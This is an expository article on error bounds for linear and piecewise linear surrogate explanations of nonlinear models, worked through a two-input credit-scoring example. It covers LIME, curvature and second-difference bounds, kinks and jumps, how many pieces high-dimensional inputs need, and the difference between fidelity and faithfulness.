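# Error bounds for piecewise linear explanations of nonlinear models, and why a close approximation need not be a faithful explanation

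## What does it mean to explain a model with linear pieces?

Many machine-learning models predict well but are hard to interpret. A credit model may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. Even a person who could see every number in such a model could not say why one applicant got a loan and another did not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes two responses. A developer can build a model simple enough to inspect directly (transparency), or keep the complex model and explain its outputs afterwards (explainability). Linear explanations are a tool for the second approach.

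Explaining a model with linear pieces means replacing it with one or more linear functions. A linear function (strictly, an affine function) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. It is easy to interpret because each weight is the amount the output changes when that input increases by one unit. Few useful models are linear, so the explainer may use one linear function that approximates the model only near a single input, or several that each cover their own region. Either way, the replacement will differ from the model, and the value of the explanation depends on how large the difference is and on what a reader can justifiably conclude when it is small.

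The model to be explained, f, is a trained function that takes a list of d numbers and returns a score. A surrogate, g, is a simpler function fitted to imitate the outputs of f, on a region or everywhere. A good surrogate matches the model even where the model is wrong, so if f wrongly refuses good borrowers, g refuses them too.

### A credit model with two inputs

Suppose that a lender scores applicants on yearly income, x₁, in tens of thousands of dollars, and existing debt, x₂, in thousands of dollars. Both run from 0 to 10. The model is

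f(x₁, x₂) = 20x₁ − x₁² − 3x₂

and the lender approves anyone with a score of 50 or more. Each thousand dollars of debt costs 3 points, whatever the applicant's situation. Income works differently. A rise from $10,000 to $20,000 adds 17 points, while a rise from $90,000 to $100,000 adds only one. A real credit model would have far more inputs and no formula that fits on a line, but this one has the feature that matters here, which is that it curves.

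Take an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $2,000. The model returns 58, an approval. The gradient at this applicant is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input moves slightly and the other stays fixed: here 12 points per $10,000 of income and −3 points per $1,000 of debt. Extending those rates in a straight line gives a linear surrogate:

g(x₁, x₂) = 58 + 12(x₁ − 4) − 3(x₂ − 2)

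The gap between g and f is exactly (x₁ − 4)², which is one point at an income of $50,000 and 16 points at $80,000. At $100,000, with the same debt, the surrogate returns 130 and the model returns 94. So the surrogate needs a neighbourhood, which is a region or a distribution of nearby points where its maker intends it to hold.

Two linear functions approximate the model better than one across all applicants. Joining the model's values at incomes of zero, $50,000 and $100,000 with straight lines gives 15x₁ − 3x₂ up to $50,000 and 50 + 5x₁ − 3x₂ above it. This function is piecewise linear, meaning it is linear on each of finitely many regions, called its pieces. It is never more than 6.25 points from the model. But for the applicant on $40,000, another $10,000 adds 12 points under the surrogate built from the gradient and 15 under the two-piece surrogate, compared with 11 under the model itself.

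The decision surface of a classifier is the set of inputs at which its output changes from one class to another. For the lender's model, it is the curve where the score equals 50, which runs from an income of about $29,300 with no debt to about $55,300 with a debt of $10,000. The linear surrogate g replaces this curve with a straight line. For an applicant with an income of $29,000 and no debt, the two scores differ by 1.21 points, but the model's score of 49.59 leads to a refusal and the surrogate's score of 50.80 leads to an approval.

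### Gradients, LIME and regional surrogates

The gradient is the oldest of the common linear explanations of modern classifiers. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it as a way to explain the probability a classifier assigns to a single example. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that input would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. One of their illustrations has two inputs and a class whose points fill a triangle. Both inputs matter equally over the whole dataset, but the gradients show that along two of the triangle's edges the prediction depends almost entirely on one input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same method to image classifiers, with one weight for each pixel, and displayed the sizes of the weights as a map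 over the picture. Computing a gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, but the gradient describes the model at a single point and doesn't show how far from that point the linear approximation stays accurate.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which requires only being able to run the model. To explain the output of a model f at an input x, LIME makes many altered copies of x, runs f on each copy z, and fits a linear function g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))². The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from x grows, and σ sets how quickly. A cap on the number of non-zero weights in g keeps the explanation short. For text, the inputs to g are the presence or absence of each word. In one demonstration, a model distinguished posts about Christianity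 from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counts LIME among the most prominent methods of its kind and surveys the many variants designed to fix its known problems with fidelity and stability.

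LIME's neighbourhood is less local than its name suggests. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) describe LIME as drawing its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, and relying on the weights alone to favour points near x. In the credit example, suppose that incomes average $60,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and that σ is about $28,000. The weighted sample then centres on $50,000, halfway between the applicant and the average, and a large sample gives income a weight of about 10 instead of the gradient's 12. Both numbers are correct, but they describe the model in different neighbourhoods.

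A local explanation covers one case, so a reader would have to compare many of them to understand the whole model. A single linear function for the whole model is usually too crude. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) describes regional surrogates as a compromise, in which the inputs are divided into regions and a simple model is fitted in each. *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (Hu, Chen and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2018) uses a tree to find the regions. The algorithm fits one linear function to the complex model's outputs, finds the split of the data that leaves the least error when each half gets its own linear fit, and repeats the search inside each half. Hu, Chen and colleagues tried it on a loan-default model that used more than 500 variables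 and about 37,000 records. With 24 of the variables and a tree at most four levels deep, the surrogate reached an R² of 0.75 against the model's outputs on test data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a constant. Surrogates with regions drawn by ordinary clustering, which ignores the model, reached at most 0.59.

More pieces reduce the error but make the explanation harder to understand. In a simulation in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) cut a tree from 32 regions to 12 because 32 were hard to interpret, and the mean squared gap on test data rose from 0.071 to 0.123. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways to explain random forests (averages of many decision trees), and the 2020 paper's method, SLIM, was the strongest general performer at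 matching numerical predictions. Local explanations can also use linear pieces. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's single linear fit with a sum of hinge functions, each of which is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the common idea. Given a region, a class of candidate surrogates and a measure of error, a candidate explains the model on that region if its complexity stays under a set threshold and its error is within a tolerance ε of the smallest error any candidate can reach. For a local explanation, the region is a ball around one input. For a global one, it is the part of the input space where people will use the model. The definition does not limit the size of the error itself. The best single linear function for the whole range of the credit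 model is off by as much as 12.5 points, yet it would qualify as an explanation even with ε at zero if the candidates were linear functions and it met the complexity threshold.

### Two ways to measure the error

So far, "error" has meant two things. The worst-case error is the largest gap between model and surrogate anywhere in a region. The average error is the mean of the gap, usually squared first, under a stated distribution of inputs. The table compares the two surrogates from the credit example on 100 imaginary applicants. Both surrogates treat debt exactly as the model does, so any error comes from how they treat income.

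| Income | Applicants | Gap, surrogate from the gradient at $40,000 | Gap, two-piece surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 30 | 1 | 6 |
| $40,000 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| $50,000 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| **Mean gap** | | 0.95 | 3.40 |
| **Mean squared gap** | | 13.55 | 17.20 |
| **Worst-case error, incomes from 0 to $100,000** | | 36 | 6.25 |

The gradient surrogate does better on both averages, but its worst-case error is almost six times as large as the other surrogate's. That may not matter to a lender that wants a summary of its typical business, but it matters a good deal to the applicant on $100,000. The averages also depend on who applies. If nine people moved from $50,000 to $100,000, the gradient surrogate's mean gap would rise to 4.10, above the other's 3.40, even though neither function had changed.

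Fidelity usually means how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's under a stated measure of error. Most published fidelity figures, including R², are averages over a set of data points. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with real outcomes. In one of Hu and colleagues' SLIM simulations, the surrogate's R² on test data was 0.998 against the model's outputs and 0.957 against the simulated outcomes. The model's own R² against those outcomes was 0.955.

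Three questions about a surrogate now come apart, and they call on different kinds of evidence.

1. How large is the error on a region? No one can check every point, so an answer needs some limit on what the model does between the points that someone has checked. A Lipschitz constant, L, limits how fast the output can change from point to point. A curvature bound, β, limits how fast the gradient can change. In the credit model β is 2, because the income rate falls by 2 for each further $10,000.
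2. Does error measured on a sample hold elsewhere? A generalisation bound is a probabilistic limit on the error over a whole distribution, given the error on a sample from it. For a local explanation much depends on its local mass, the share of the data distribution that falls inside its region, because a region with little mass will contain few sampled points.
3. Does a small error make the explanation faithful? Better measurement of the error cannot settle this one, because faithfulness is a different property.

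### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's output depends on. Suppose that every applicant in the lender's files pays exactly a quarter of their income in rent. A surrogate written in terms of rent can match the model's scores on those files as closely as one written in terms of income. But the model does not use rent. If an applicant moved somewhere cheaper and their income stayed the same, the surrogate's score would fall and the model's would not change. The surrogate has high fidelity on the files, but it wrongly presents rent as a reason for the model's scores.

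Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar distinction. They call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and they define fidelity as the degree to which an explanatory model can mimic the original model's decisions. They observe that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without endorsing it, and the rent example is a counterexample, at least for predictions on the lender's files. Mairhöfer and colleagues raise the practical concern that a surrogate which closely reproduces a forest's predictions may use different variables and so mislead.

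*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that many authors nevertheless use the two words interchangeably. The habit goes back at least to LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME's loss as a measure of how "unfaithful" the surrogate is, but define it as a weighted squared gap between outputs, which is an average error. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) likewise treats LIME's unfaithfulness as the opposite of fidelity. Readers who see an explanation called "locally faithful" should therefore check what its authors measured, since it was often the match between outputs.

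The confusion is partly carelessness, but faithfulness is also hard to define. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that no one can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness by the model's behaviour for a particular input, without mentioning reasoning, and they include fidelity measures that target the same requirement. Their definition brings fidelity and faithfulness closer together, since an explanation that predicts how the model responds to the right input changes meets much of their requirement. Which changes are the right ones is still an open question, and they show that established measures can rank the same two explanations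 in opposite orders.

Credit is one area where the distinction has legal force. A US lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of the rule, which requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A notice that gave the applicant's rent as a reason would not meet that requirement, however small the surrogate's error on the lender's files.

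## How far can a linear approximation be from a curved function?

In the credit example, the model's formula gave the surrogate's error exactly. For most models, a guarantee has to rely on less specific information, such as a bound on the curvature. A short calculus argument then converts that bound into a limit on the worst-case error over a whole neighbourhood.

### The error of the tangent

The tangent at an input y is the linear function that has the same value and gradient as the model there. Suppose that another input, x, lies at a distance r from y. Along the straight line from y to x, the model's output changes at a rate set by its gradient at each point, while the tangent's output keeps changing at the rate set by the gradient at y. The error therefore comes entirely from how much the gradient changes on the way. At a fraction t of the distance, it has changed by at most βtr, where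 β is the curvature bound. Multiplying by r and adding up over t from 0 to 1 gives

|f(x) − tangent(x)| ≤ ∫₀¹ βtr · r dt = βr²/2

*Convex Optimization* (2014) proves this for any number of inputs. If the model has second derivatives, β can be the largest absolute value of the second derivative along any straight line in the neighbourhood. Halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter.

In the credit model β is 2, so the bound is r². This equals the tangent's error for an applicant whose income differs by r, but the error is zero for an applicant who differs only in debt. β measures how much the model bends in the direction where it bends most, so the bound can be far larger than the error in other directions.

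A logistic model is a more typical classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, z = w·x + b, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second derivative of σ is at most 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, in absolute value. A step in the direction of w changes z by the step's length times the length of w, so the curvature with respect to the inputs is the second derivative of σ times the square of w's length. For a weight vector of length 4, β is 16 × 0.096, or about 1.54. The tangent's error is then at most about 0.19 at r = 0.5 and 0.008 at r = 0.1.

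The proof's error bound of 0.19 is large for a probability, and the actual error can come close to it. A tangent drawn where this model returns 0.69 can reach 1.12 at a distance of 0.5, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The model returns 0.94 at that distance, so the error is about 0.175.

A Lipschitz constant alone guarantees much less. The steepest slope of σ is 1/4, so this model has L = 1, and a constant surrogate equal to the model's value at y could be out by as much as 0.1 at r = 0.1. The curvature bound is about 13 times tighter at that distance. It also gives the radius within which the error stays within a tolerance ε, r = √(2ε/β), which is 0.11 for ε = 0.01. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the weights grow. With a weight vector of length 40, β is 154 and the bound at r = 0.1 is 0.77, which is almost no guarantee for a probability. β is also easy to find here only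 because the model is much simpler than a trained network.

### The best line over an interval

For a function of one input, we can find the exact constants. Let f be defined on an interval [a, b] of length h, and let M bound the size of its second derivative. The obvious linear approximation is the chord, which joins the values of f at the two ends. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, works out the chord's error for f(x) = cx². At a fraction t of the way across, the gap between the chord and the curve is ch²(t − t²), which peaks in the middle at ch²/4. The second derivative is 2c, so taking M = 2c gives a peak of Mh²/8.

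No other function with the same M does worse. Let q(x) = (M/2)(x − a)(b − x), which is the gap for a function that bends at the full rate M everywhere, and let e be f minus its chord. Both are zero at the ends. The second derivative of q − e is −M − f″, which is never positive, so the graph of q − e is an arch and cannot dip below zero between the ends. Hence e ≤ q. The same argument with the sign of e reversed gives −e ≤ q, so the chord's error is never more than the peak of q:

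error of the chord ≤ Mh²/8

The chord is easy to improve. If f bends only upwards, the chord lies above it between the endpoints. Lowering the chord by half of the largest gap reduces the largest error to at most Mh²/16. This error occurs at both ends, where the line is now below f, and at a point between them, where it is still above f. Liu and Liang (2019), in *Optimal Function Approximation with Relu Neural Networks*, use a classical theorem of Chebyshev to show that this is the best line. By that theorem, the largest error of the best line must occur at three or more points with alternating signs. Even if f bends both ways, the error is at most Mh²/16 for a line that meets f at two points, one about 15% of the interval's length from each end.

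For the credit model across incomes from 0 to $100,000, M is 2 and h is 10, so the chord is off by up to 25 points and the best line by up to 12.5. The tangent at $50,000 is also off by up to 25. All three lines have the same slope, 10 points per $10,000, and differ only in height. Replacing the chord with the best line would halve the worst-case error without changing the weight that a reader sees. For any function that bends only one way, the best line has the same slope as the chord, so its weight is the average rate of change over the interval. The rate for a particular applicant may differ widely from that average, and in this model it falls from 20 points per $10,000 at an income of zero to 0 at $100,000.

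Measuring the average error changes the constants but not the dependence on h. *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (Berjón, Gallego and colleagues, 2015) compares the chord with the line that minimises the squared error, for intervals short enough that the second derivative hardly varies. The squared error integrated over the interval is M²h⁵/120 for the chord and M²h⁵/720 for the best line. Dividing by h and taking the square root gives typical errors of about Mh²/11 for the chord and Mh²/27 for the best line.

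### How many pieces a given error requires

Since the error grows with h², shorter pieces help a great deal. Where the second derivative is roughly constant, the best line on a piece of length h errs by |f″|h²/16. Setting this equal to a tolerance ε gives h = 4√(ε/|f″|), so each unit of the input's range needs √|f″|/(4√ε) pieces. Adding up over the whole range gives the number of pieces, n:

n ≈ (1/(4√ε)) ∫ √|f″(x)| dx

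In *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, Sasao, Frenzen and Butler (2010) studied this question for high-speed circuits that compute functions with line segments. Wei gives the formula for functions with three continuous derivatives, but it becomes accurate only as ε becomes small. For a function that bends upwards throughout, Liu and Liang prove that, for any n, the worst-case error of the best n-piece approximation lies between m(b − a)²/(16n²) and M(b − a)²/(16n²), where m and M are the smallest and largest values of the second derivative.

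The function x² on the interval from 0 to 1 is a simple example. Its second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the two limits are equal and the error with n pieces is exactly 1/(8n²). The error is 1/8 with one piece, the line x − 1/8, about 0.014 with three, and about 0.008 with four. An error of 0.01 therefore needs four pieces, or five if they are chords instead of best lines. Making the error 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many pieces, which a computer can handle easily but which is a problem for a reader. At a tolerance of 0.0001, x² needs 36 pieces, more than the 32 regions that Hu and colleagues found hard to interpret in their surrogate.

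The error also depends on where the pieces meet. Liu and Liang show that in the best arrangement every piece has the same worst-case error. If one piece has a larger error than its neighbour, moving their shared breakpoint into the worse piece shortens that piece and lowers its error, but raises the neighbour's. The larger error keeps falling until the two are equal. Because a piece's error depends on |f″|h², equal errors require shorter pieces where the curvature is higher.

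The function x⁴ is nearly flat close to 0 and bends sharply close to 1. Four linear pieces of equal length between 0 and 1 have errors of up to 0.036. Moving the breakpoints to 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87 reduces the maximum error to 0.015, even though the first piece now covers half the range. When the allowed error is small, equal pieces require about twice as many breakpoints as well-chosen unequal pieces. If the goal is a small average error, the breakpoints should be slightly less concentrated where the function bends sharply. Berjón and colleagues set the density of breakpoints in proportion to |f″| to the power 2/5, whereas the worst-case formula implies a power of 1/2.

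A function may need only a few linear pieces even when the bound on its curvature is very large. For the logistic function, the integral of √|σ″| over the whole number line is only about 2.4, because the function is almost flat outside the stretch where the probability rises. The formula gives six pieces for an error of 0.01, and the true minimum is seven. Multiplying the weight by ten raises the largest second derivative a hundredfold, but it also makes the curved stretch a tenth as wide, so the number of pieces does not change. A steep logistic model is therefore hard to approximate with one tangent, but a few well-placed pieces approximate it as closely as they would a gentler one.

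For functions of one input, the problem of finding the smallest number of pieces is nearly solved. Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe (2026), in *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions*, describe a 2025 algorithm that solved every benchmark problem in negligible time. Where the function bends only one way, the algorithm finds how far each piece can extend by repeatedly halving the search interval. It needs a slower method only near points where the direction of bending changes. No exact method exists for the general problem with two or more inputs.

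### Why no linear surrogate does much better

The bounds so far are upper limits, which leaves open the possibility that a cleverly chosen line could have an error that shrinks faster than r². It cannot, except where the curvature is zero. Take three equally spaced inputs on a straight line, x − s, x and x + s, where the step s has length r. Every linear function g satisfies

g(x + s) + g(x − s) − 2g(x) = 0

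The same combination for f is its second difference, which measures how far f bends between the three points. If g is within E of f at all three, the second difference of f can be at most 4E in size, because the middle point counts twice. So E is at least a quarter of the second difference. If the second derivative along the line is at least m, the second difference is at least mr², and

worst-case error of any linear surrogate ≥ mr²/4

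With h = 2r and constant curvature, this equals the best-line error of Mh²/16. In the credit model, every linear surrogate is off by at least half a point for some applicant whose income is within $10,000 of $40,000. The tangent is off by up to one point over that range, so the best line halves the maximum error.

Points of zero curvature are an exception, and a logistic model has them where the probability is 0.5, since σ has a second derivative of zero there. For the model with a weight vector of length 4, a tangent drawn at such a point has an error of 0.0013 at r = 0.1, about a sixth of the general bound. If the lender approves at a probability of 0.5, the curvature is zero where the decision changes, though this is not guaranteed for more complex models.

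The limit also applies to the average error. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) proves that n linear pieces on the interval from 0 to 1 cannot bring the mean squared gap to a quadratic below c²/(180n⁴), where c is the coefficient of x². The root mean squared gap is therefore again at least of order 1/n². The same rate applies to other functions with continuous second derivatives, provided they are curved somewhere. A step in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) helps explain why the result for quadratics extends to them. On an interval of length 1/N, a smooth function differs from a suitable quadratic by an amount of order 1/N³, while a line's error against that quadratic is of order 1/N². On short enough intervals, the first difference is too small to cancel the line's error.

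The second difference also gives an upper limit on the error, without requiring derivatives. Whitney's theorem, which *On Whitney type inequalities for local anisotropic polynomial approximation* (2010) extends to several inputs, shows that the error of the best line on an interval and the largest second difference within it are each at most a constant times the other. The upper constant for a line is 1/2, according to *Polynomial approximation on convex subsets of R^n*. So for any continuous function of one input, the best line's error is between a quarter and a half of the largest second difference. *Whitney-type estimates for convex functions* (2023) describes the usual approach, which is to apply the estimate to each piece separately and let the number of pieces grow. The estimate can therefore bound the error for functions that are not smooth, including many of the models that people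 most want to explain.

### Kinks and jumps

A kink is a point where the slope changes suddenly but the output does not jump. If the slope changes by s at some income, the largest second difference within a distance r of the kink is sr, and the best line has a maximum error of exactly sr/4. This error shrinks only in proportion to r.

If the model's output jumps by an amount J, a continuous surrogate must be wrong by at least J/2 on one side of the jump, because its own value is almost the same just before the jump and just after it. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not lower this bound as long as the jump remains inside it.

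The table compares three versions of the lender's model near an income of $50,000. The smooth version is the original. The version with a kink adds 15 points per $10,000 of income below $50,000 and 5 points per $10,000 above it. The version with a jump adds 10 points for incomes above $50,000, and income has no other effect. Each entry is the smallest worst-case error that any line can achieve.

| Incomes covered | Smooth | Kink | Jump |
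|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to $70,000 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| $40,000 to $60,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| $49,000 to $51,000 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 5 |

Kinks are common in neural networks. Many use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Liu and Liang point out that adding, scaling and applying ReLU to piecewise linear functions produces another piecewise linear function. So a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever one of its units switches on or off. Inside a piece, the tangent has no error. Beyond the edge of the piece, the error can grow in proportion to the distance, and the gradient can't be used to tell how near that edge is. For an applicant on $49,900 in the version with a kink, the gradient is 15 points per $10,000, but that rate no longer holds after a raise of $100.

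No curvature bound holds across a kink, because the gradient jumps there. A piecewise linear surrogate can avoid the problem by placing a breakpoint at the kink. For a ReLU network, doing this at every kink would reproduce the model exactly, but the result could be far too long to read. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* gives an upper bound of (2m)^l on the number of linear pieces along any straight line, for a network with l layers of at most m units each, which is eight million for three layers of 100 units.

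*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes how a decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and returns a single constant for each of its final groups, or leaves. The tree's output therefore jumps at thresholds. Random forests and credit models that add up many such trees also have these jumps, though each may be small. The gradient of such a model is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist, so using the gradient as an explanation would imply that no input matters.

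A surrogate can match a jump only if it also jumps at the same place. The regional surrogates of Hu and colleagues can do this because the fits in neighbouring regions need not meet. A continuous surrogate can still have a small average error if it rises steeply across the threshold, because the large errors then affect only a narrow band of inputs. Its worst-case error is still at least J/2, and the applicants in that band are those whose scores the threshold decides.

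Smoothing the jumps does little to make the tangent more useful. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace each threshold in their surrogate trees with an S-shaped curve, tanh(γu), where u is the distance past the threshold and a larger γ makes the curve steeper. The smoothed function has a finite β, but β grows with γ² for a jump of a given size. A curve steep enough to behave like the original threshold has a β so large that the tangent is guaranteed to be accurate only in a tiny neighbourhood.

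The weight from a line fitted across a jump also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose someone fits a line by least squares to incomes spread evenly around the 10-point jump. Over $10,000 on either side, the slope is 7.5 points per $10,000. Over $1,000 on either side, it is 75 points per $10,000. For a smooth model, the fitted weight approaches the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. Here it grows without limit, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

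## How many pieces does a model with many inputs need?

With one input, making the worst-case error 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many linear pieces. With more inputs, the number of pieces needed rises much more steeply. One way to build the approximation is to divide the input space into equal cubes and fit a linear function in each. Halving the sides of the cubes cuts the error to about a quarter, as it does for one input, but replaces each cube with 2^d smaller ones, where d is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that means about a million times as many pieces.

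An error of ε therefore requires cubes with sides proportional to √ε, so their number is proportional to ε^(−d/2). *On Solution Functions of Optimization* (2022) derives a count of the same order for functions with continuous second derivatives. The proof works by writing the function as the difference of two convex functions, which bend only upwards, and approximating each with tangents at closely spaced points. These counts are sufficient, but a better choice of pieces might need far fewer. For some very simple functions, however, no choice of convex pieces avoids this growth.

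### The sum of squares

Let f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² on the unit cube, where every input runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear function g is within ε of f on a convex piece, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If two points in the piece are a distance D apart, their midpoint is also in the piece, and the second difference of f over the three points is D²/2. The second difference of g is zero because g is linear, and g is within ε of f at all three points, so the second difference of f is at most 4ε. Therefore D² ≤ 8ε, and the piece's diameter is at most 2√(2ε).

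Of all shapes with a given diameter, the ball has the largest volume. The piece therefore has at most the volume of a ball of radius √(2ε). The pieces must fill a cube of volume 1, which gives

number of pieces ≥ 1 / (V_d · (2ε)^(d/2))

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

The values of f run from 0 to d, so an error of 1% of the range is d/100. For that error, the table gives the lower bound, the number of equal cubes that would be enough, and the number of line segments needed to draw the curve for each input separately.

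| Inputs | Lower bound on convex pieces | Equal cubes that suffice | Segments, one curve per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,226 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 20 | about 370,000 | about 1.1 trillion | 80 |

The tolerance in this table increases as inputs are added, because the range of f grows. With ε fixed at 0.01, a model with ten inputs would need more than 120 million pieces. For 20 inputs, halving the tolerance multiplies the lower bound by 1,024.

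The exact minimum number of pieces equals the smallest number of balls of radius √(2ε) that can cover the cube. Every piece with an error of at most ε fits inside such a ball, centred on the point of the piece where f − g is smallest, so a surrogate with n pieces gives a cover by n balls. Conversely, given n balls that cover the cube, we can build a surrogate by taking the tangents to f at the centres, using the highest tangent at each input, and adding ε. The sum of squares exceeds its tangent at a point by the squared distance from that point, so the highest tangent is below f by at most 2ε, and adding ε leaves an error of at most ε.

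Pirani (2026), in *DC decompositions and cutting-plane approximation*, proves a similar equality for every convex quadratic. The smallest number of tangents equals the smallest number of balls needed to cover the region after rescaling each direction according to how much the function bends along it. The best coverings are hard to find. A hexagonal arrangement is best in the plane, but *Optimal recovery of functions determined by second-order differential operators* (2025) reports that even the best regular arrangement is unknown in six or more dimensions.

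If the pieces did not have to be convex, 50 would be enough for any number of inputs. Someone could divide the range of f into 50 equal bands, group the inputs whose outputs fall in the same band, and assign each group the middle value of its band. But the groups would be curved shells, and a reader would have to compute the model's output to find out which shell an applicant belonged to.

### Average error grows much more slowly

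The lower bound concerns the worst-case error, but the average error for the same function can be small even with a single linear piece. Suppose the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The linear function that minimises the mean squared error is the sum of the terms xᵢ − 1/6. Its root mean squared error is √(d/180), because the errors from different inputs partly cancel. For 20 inputs that is 0.33, or 1.7% of the range, and R² is 0.94.

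With 56 or more inputs, the typical error of this one linear function is below 1% of the range. At the corners of the cube, however, where every input is 0 or 1, the error is a sixth of the range. A developer who reported only the average error could justifiably say that one piece was enough, but guaranteeing a small error for every applicant would require an extremely large number of pieces.

### Structure can matter more than the number of pieces

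The last column of the table shows a way to avoid the growth. The sum of squares has a separate term for each input, so a reader can understand it from one small chart per input. Four segments approximate each curve to within 1/128. For 20 inputs, the total error is at most 20/128, or about 0.16, which is less than 1% of the range.

As a function of all 20 inputs, this surrogate has 4²⁰ pieces, or about 1.1 trillion, because each combination of segments is a separate piece. It is still much easier to read than a list of 370,000 unrelated linear functions. The number of pieces measures how finely a surrogate divides the inputs, and is a good guide to readability only if the reader has to study the pieces one at a time.

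A model that bends in only a few directions also needs fewer pieces than its number of inputs suggests. Pirani shows that for quadratics the exponent depends on how many independent directions the function bends in. The logistic model bends only along its weight vector, so the seven pieces that give an error of 0.01 for the one-input curve are enough for any number of inputs. Similarly, the credit model bends only with income.

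Pirani gives an example from optimisation, the function x₁⁴ minus a multiple of the squares of the other inputs. The method approximates one convex part of the function with tangents and keeps the rest exact. If the convex part is x₁⁴ alone, at most about 99 tangents are needed for an error of 0.01. If it is instead a quadratic that bends equally in all directions, the bound for ten inputs is about 8 × 10²⁴. The function is the same in both cases, and only the way of splitting it differs. Both figures are upper limits, so the true numbers may be closer together.

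Charts that show one input at a time can't capture interactions between inputs. For the product x₁x₂ on the unit square, adding the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and subtracting those at (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives 1. The same calculation gives 0 for any sum of one-input curves, so such a sum must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the four corners, however many segments the curves have. Two curves can reproduce the product if one takes x₁ + x₂ as its input and the other takes x₁ − x₂, because x₁x₂ equals a quarter of (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)². But the reader would then have to interpret the sum and difference of two inputs, which may be possible for income and debt but probably isn't for a mixture of 20 inputs.

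### Finding the fewest pieces

For most functions, no formula gives the minimum number of pieces, so finding it takes a search. Duguet and colleagues study this search as the corridor fitting problem. A lower function and an upper function form a corridor, and the goal is to find a piecewise linear function that stays inside it everywhere and has as few pieces as possible. For a worst-case error of δ, the corridor runs from f − δ to f + δ. The pieces are convex, and the surrogate may jump where they meet.

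With one input, extending each piece from the left as far as the corridor allows uses the fewest pieces, because stopping earlier would only leave more for the next piece to cover. With two inputs, there is no left end to start from. A piece can be a polygon of any shape, and choosing the largest one may leave gaps that take several more pieces to fill. Exact methods exist for a few functions of two inputs, such as the distance from the origin when the tolerance is a percentage. For other functions, researchers have used search methods that find good surrogates but don't guarantee the fewest pieces.

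Duguet and colleagues provide the first general lower bounds. They select a finite set of points and look for pairs that cannot share a piece because no linear function stays inside the corridor along the line between them. They also look for larger groups that cannot share a piece. They then colour the points so that no incompatible pair or group is all one colour. Any valid surrogate gives such a colouring, with one colour per piece, so the smallest possible number of colours is a lower bound on the number of pieces. For the sum of squares, two points are incompatible exactly when they are more than 2√(2ε) apart, which is the diameter limit found above.

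The standard test set has 45 cases, made from nine functions of two inputs at five tolerances each. In 16 of them, the lower bound on the number of pieces equals the number in the smallest known surrogate, so the minimum is known. Most of these 16 need six pieces or fewer. In seven other cases, the two numbers differ by one. The ratio of the smallest known size to the lower bound is largest, at about 3.8, for the product xy, with x from 2 to 8 and y from 2 to 4, at a tolerance of 0.05. The minimum for that case is between 13 and 49 pieces.

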